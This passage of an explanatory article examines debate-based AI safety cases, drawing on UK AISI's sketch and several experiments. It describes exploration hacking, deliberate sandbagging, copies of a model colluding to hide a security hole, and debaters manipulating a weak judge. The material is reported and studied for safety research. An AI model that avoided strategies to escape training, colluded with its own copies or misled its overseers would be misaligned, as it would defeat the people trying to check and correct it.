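The honest side can also have the harder job. In a further test, the researchers froze Alice and used the answer key to reward Bob. He learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well, but improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict by supporting correct solutions and refuting wrong ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that persuading the judge of a true solution is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

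The rewards in those tests aren't directly comparable, and noisy verdicts may have slowed Bob's learning, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result shows a weakness in the argument for equal sides, because a copy of the newer model could know exactly where the security hole is and still fail to convince the manager.

### When training doesn't find the honest strategy

Even if honesty is the best strategy in theory, training improves a model in small steps and may settle on a different strategy. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate, in which the prover breaks a claim into pieces and the estimator gives a probability for each piece. Both sides started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and then learned separately. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to the verdicts of a much stronger model. The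 prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

Training led the pair to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or to produce exchanges that carried no useful information, instead of settling into honest play. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size isn't the whole explanation, and that rewards can favour honesty in theory without making it learnable in practice. But their experiment is weak evidence about larger models. In runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed even to produce a valid probability.

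The much more capable models in the August 2026 experiment did learn, but their progress stopped early. Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, below the level she reached with the answer key. The researchers also matched each side against slightly earlier and later versions of the other, because a steady win rate could mean either that learning had stopped or that both sides were improving at the same speed. In these matches, Bob made clear progress for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for about 40%.

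Neither side was necessarily playing its best at that point. Bob's success at classifying solutions suggests he had abilities he wasn't using as a critic. Training may have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help, that was still far from the global equilibrium required by the safety case's first claim.

UK AISI's researchers offer only weak evidence that training can reach the global one. Computers can efficiently solve some simple leader-follower games, but debates between language models are far more complicated. A model may also have learned something from thousands of examples that it can't turn into a step-by-step argument. A commenter on the online version of the sketch doubted that two superhuman debaters would learn to explain subtle truths, and expected them to compete at manipulating the judge. One of the researchers replied that honesty has a better chance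 when a debate narrows to one small claim, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency, but acknowledged that this might not work. The August 2026 debates didn't narrow in this way, and the shouting in front of the weakened judge looks like a mild version of the manipulation the commenter expected.

### When a model avoids the honest strategy on purpose

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model produces during training. Suppose the newer model has the goal of leaving a security hole in place. If it never mentions the hole when it plays the critic, training never rewards that argument or makes it more likely. This is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Using a copy as the critic doesn't prevent this, because the copy may have the same reason not to mention the hole.

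The safety case therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. UK AISI's researchers don't know how to get one and call this a major gap. They suggest training Bob further while keeping Alice's strategy fixed. If her reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. However, if Bob was avoiding an argument, he could keep avoiding it during the extra training, so the test would also need a way to make him try it. Another idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model and see how much better the best of them are.

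The researchers see an advantage in not having to define or detect scheming, only to show that a model isn't giving up reward. A commenter on UK AISI's post objected that most of the difficulty remains. If the model knows a password that a person could check but that the model would almost never type by chance, a full guarantee would require getting the model to reveal it. A developer who could do that for any secret could make the model share everything it knows that people can verify, which may be nearly as hard as aligning the model.

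The commenter thought practical methods could handle some cases at some levels of capability. The sketch assumes a model that is only slightly superhuman, so it may not need the full guarantee. But the commenter also raised a problem that applies at any level of capability. More training will probably always make the debaters a little better, so the company needs some other way to know when they are good enough.

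Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested how well training removes this kind of behaviour by building it into models deliberately. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B to go along with another model's lies about health, using only questions it could answer correctly by itself. It caught just 8% of those lies. They then trained it as a critic with judges of different strengths. Disagreeing with a lie always earned a reward of 1. Accepting a health lie earned 0 with probability $c$ and 1 otherwise, for an average of

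$$1 - c$$

Honesty therefore earned the highest reward with every judge, but when $c$ was 0.1, the advantage was small, a reward of 1 instead of an average of 0.9. After 6,380 training steps with a perfect judge, the critic caught about 74% of the health lies and was still improving. A critic without the bad habit had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The weaker the judge, the further the critic with the bad habit lagged behind. In a deployed system, the judge would be weakest on the questions where oversight matters most.

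The August 2026 experiment gives some reason for optimism. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she obeyed at first and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The researchers call this a mild test, and training may override a prompt much more easily than a goal already learned.

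### When copies cooperate

Within a single debate, two copies of a model have nothing to gain from cooperating, because their rewards add up to a constant. They have reason to cooperate only if both want something outside the game, such as approval of a false audit. Two copies of a scheming model could easily share such a goal, and they could cooperate without communicating if each stayed silent in the expectation that the other would too.

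Two copies of one model might cooperate instead of exposing each other's flaws, but UK AISI points out that a debater who ignores a flaw gives up the reward for exposing it. If either copy tries the honest argument, training should reinforce it and the cooperation should break down. This makes cooperation a form of exploration hacking, so a guarantee against exploration hacking would also cover cooperation. Without that guarantee, the company has no assurance that the copies are really opposing each other. The judge might cooperate with them too, although a much less capable judge might be unable to.

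Two experiments could have revealed cooperation between the two sides. Brown and colleagues had copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debate multiple-choice questions and told both sides to do badly on health questions. Their accuracy on health recovered much more slowly than on other subjects, and longer debates slowed the recovery further. The debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on the rest, which counted against the researchers' initial suspicion that they were cooperating.

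In the August 2026 experiment, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the weakened judge. Early on, Bob sometimes conceded to plainly wrong mathematics, which is consistent with cooperation. By the end, Alice's accuracy had recovered to roughly its normal peak, although Bob was still inventing errors and the judge was less reliable than usual.

Neither experiment tested models that had both a tendency to cooperate and the ability to do it well. Outside debate, AI agents have already worked together in ways their developers didn't intend. An older model from a separate training run may be less likely to share the newer model's aims, which is one advantage it has over an equal opponent.

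### From two sides to one model

After training, the company may deploy only Alice. The manager then gets an audit that nobody has challenged, as in open consultancy.

Some of the benefit carries over to a model working alone. The accuracy figures in the August 2026 experiment are for Alice's first solution, before Bob says anything. They show that debate training can make a lone adviser right slightly more often on new problems of the same kind, but not that it helps a judge recognise the answers that are still wrong.

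The benefit may not reach every topic. When Brown and colleagues trained their debaters only on subjects other than health, accuracy on health barely improved while the debaters were instructed to do badly on it. The researchers call this failure to carry over *generalisation splitting*. Without the instruction, the improvement carried over almost completely. When half of the training questions were about health, accuracy on health recovered at the same rate with or without the instruction. The debaters were poor at hiding their bad answers, and judges tended to penalise them for trying, but reasoning about the instruction seems to have been enough to stop lessons from other subjects carrying over.

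This could be a problem for the audit, because the company can train only on programs it has chosen for the purpose. If the newer model reasons differently about a program that matters to it, good behaviour on the training programs might not carry over. Brown and colleagues used fairly small models and didn't test realistic countermeasures, so it is too early to say how likely this is.

In UK AISI's safety case, the company avoids the problem by continuing debate training during deployment. It uses debate to evaluate every answer and action, and regularly retrains the model with the same rewards as before. A version of the model trained for the purpose also debates each finished research paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, its chance of passing three would be 0.8%. But a paper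 that exploits a fixed blind spot in the judge could pass all three.

The opponent therefore stays in the system, even though the user sees only one adviser. Let $\rho$ be the most harm that one decision can do, $k$ the delay before retraining, measured in decisions, $T$ the total number of decisions and $\varepsilon'$ the error rate that remains when debate training works as intended. Ignoring constant factors, the total harm is at most about

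$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho \varepsilon' T$$

The first term accounts for the time it takes to correct the model when its behaviour changes, and the second accounts for the errors that debate training doesn't remove. With $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 1\%$, both terms equal $10{,}000\rho$ after a million decisions. After 100 million decisions, the first is $100{,}000\rho$ and the second is $1{,}000{,}000\rho$. Retraining more often reduces only the first term.

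Since retraining corrects mistakes after they happen, the safety case applies only where a few mistakes can't do much damage. In the sketch, the model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, and then the company resets everything. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions per session, 1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a research project takes 50 bad actions. An average session would have ten bad actions, too few to sabotage the project.

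But an average of 1% over 100 sessions would also allow a model to behave perfectly in 99 of them and badly throughout the remaining one. Retraining during the session might stop it partway, if the debates revealed what it was doing. Resetting the data centre should keep sessions from building on one another, although UK AISI's researchers acknowledge that copies of the model might coordinate without contact.

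The manager's audit is a high-stakes decision, because a single approval releases the program. If the audit is false, retraining the model afterwards won't close the security hole. For high-stakes decisions, UK AISI's researchers suggest applying debate to the actions a model is considering before it takes them, but they are far from confident that this will be enough. In the audit, the copy arguing against release would have to make its case before the manager signs.
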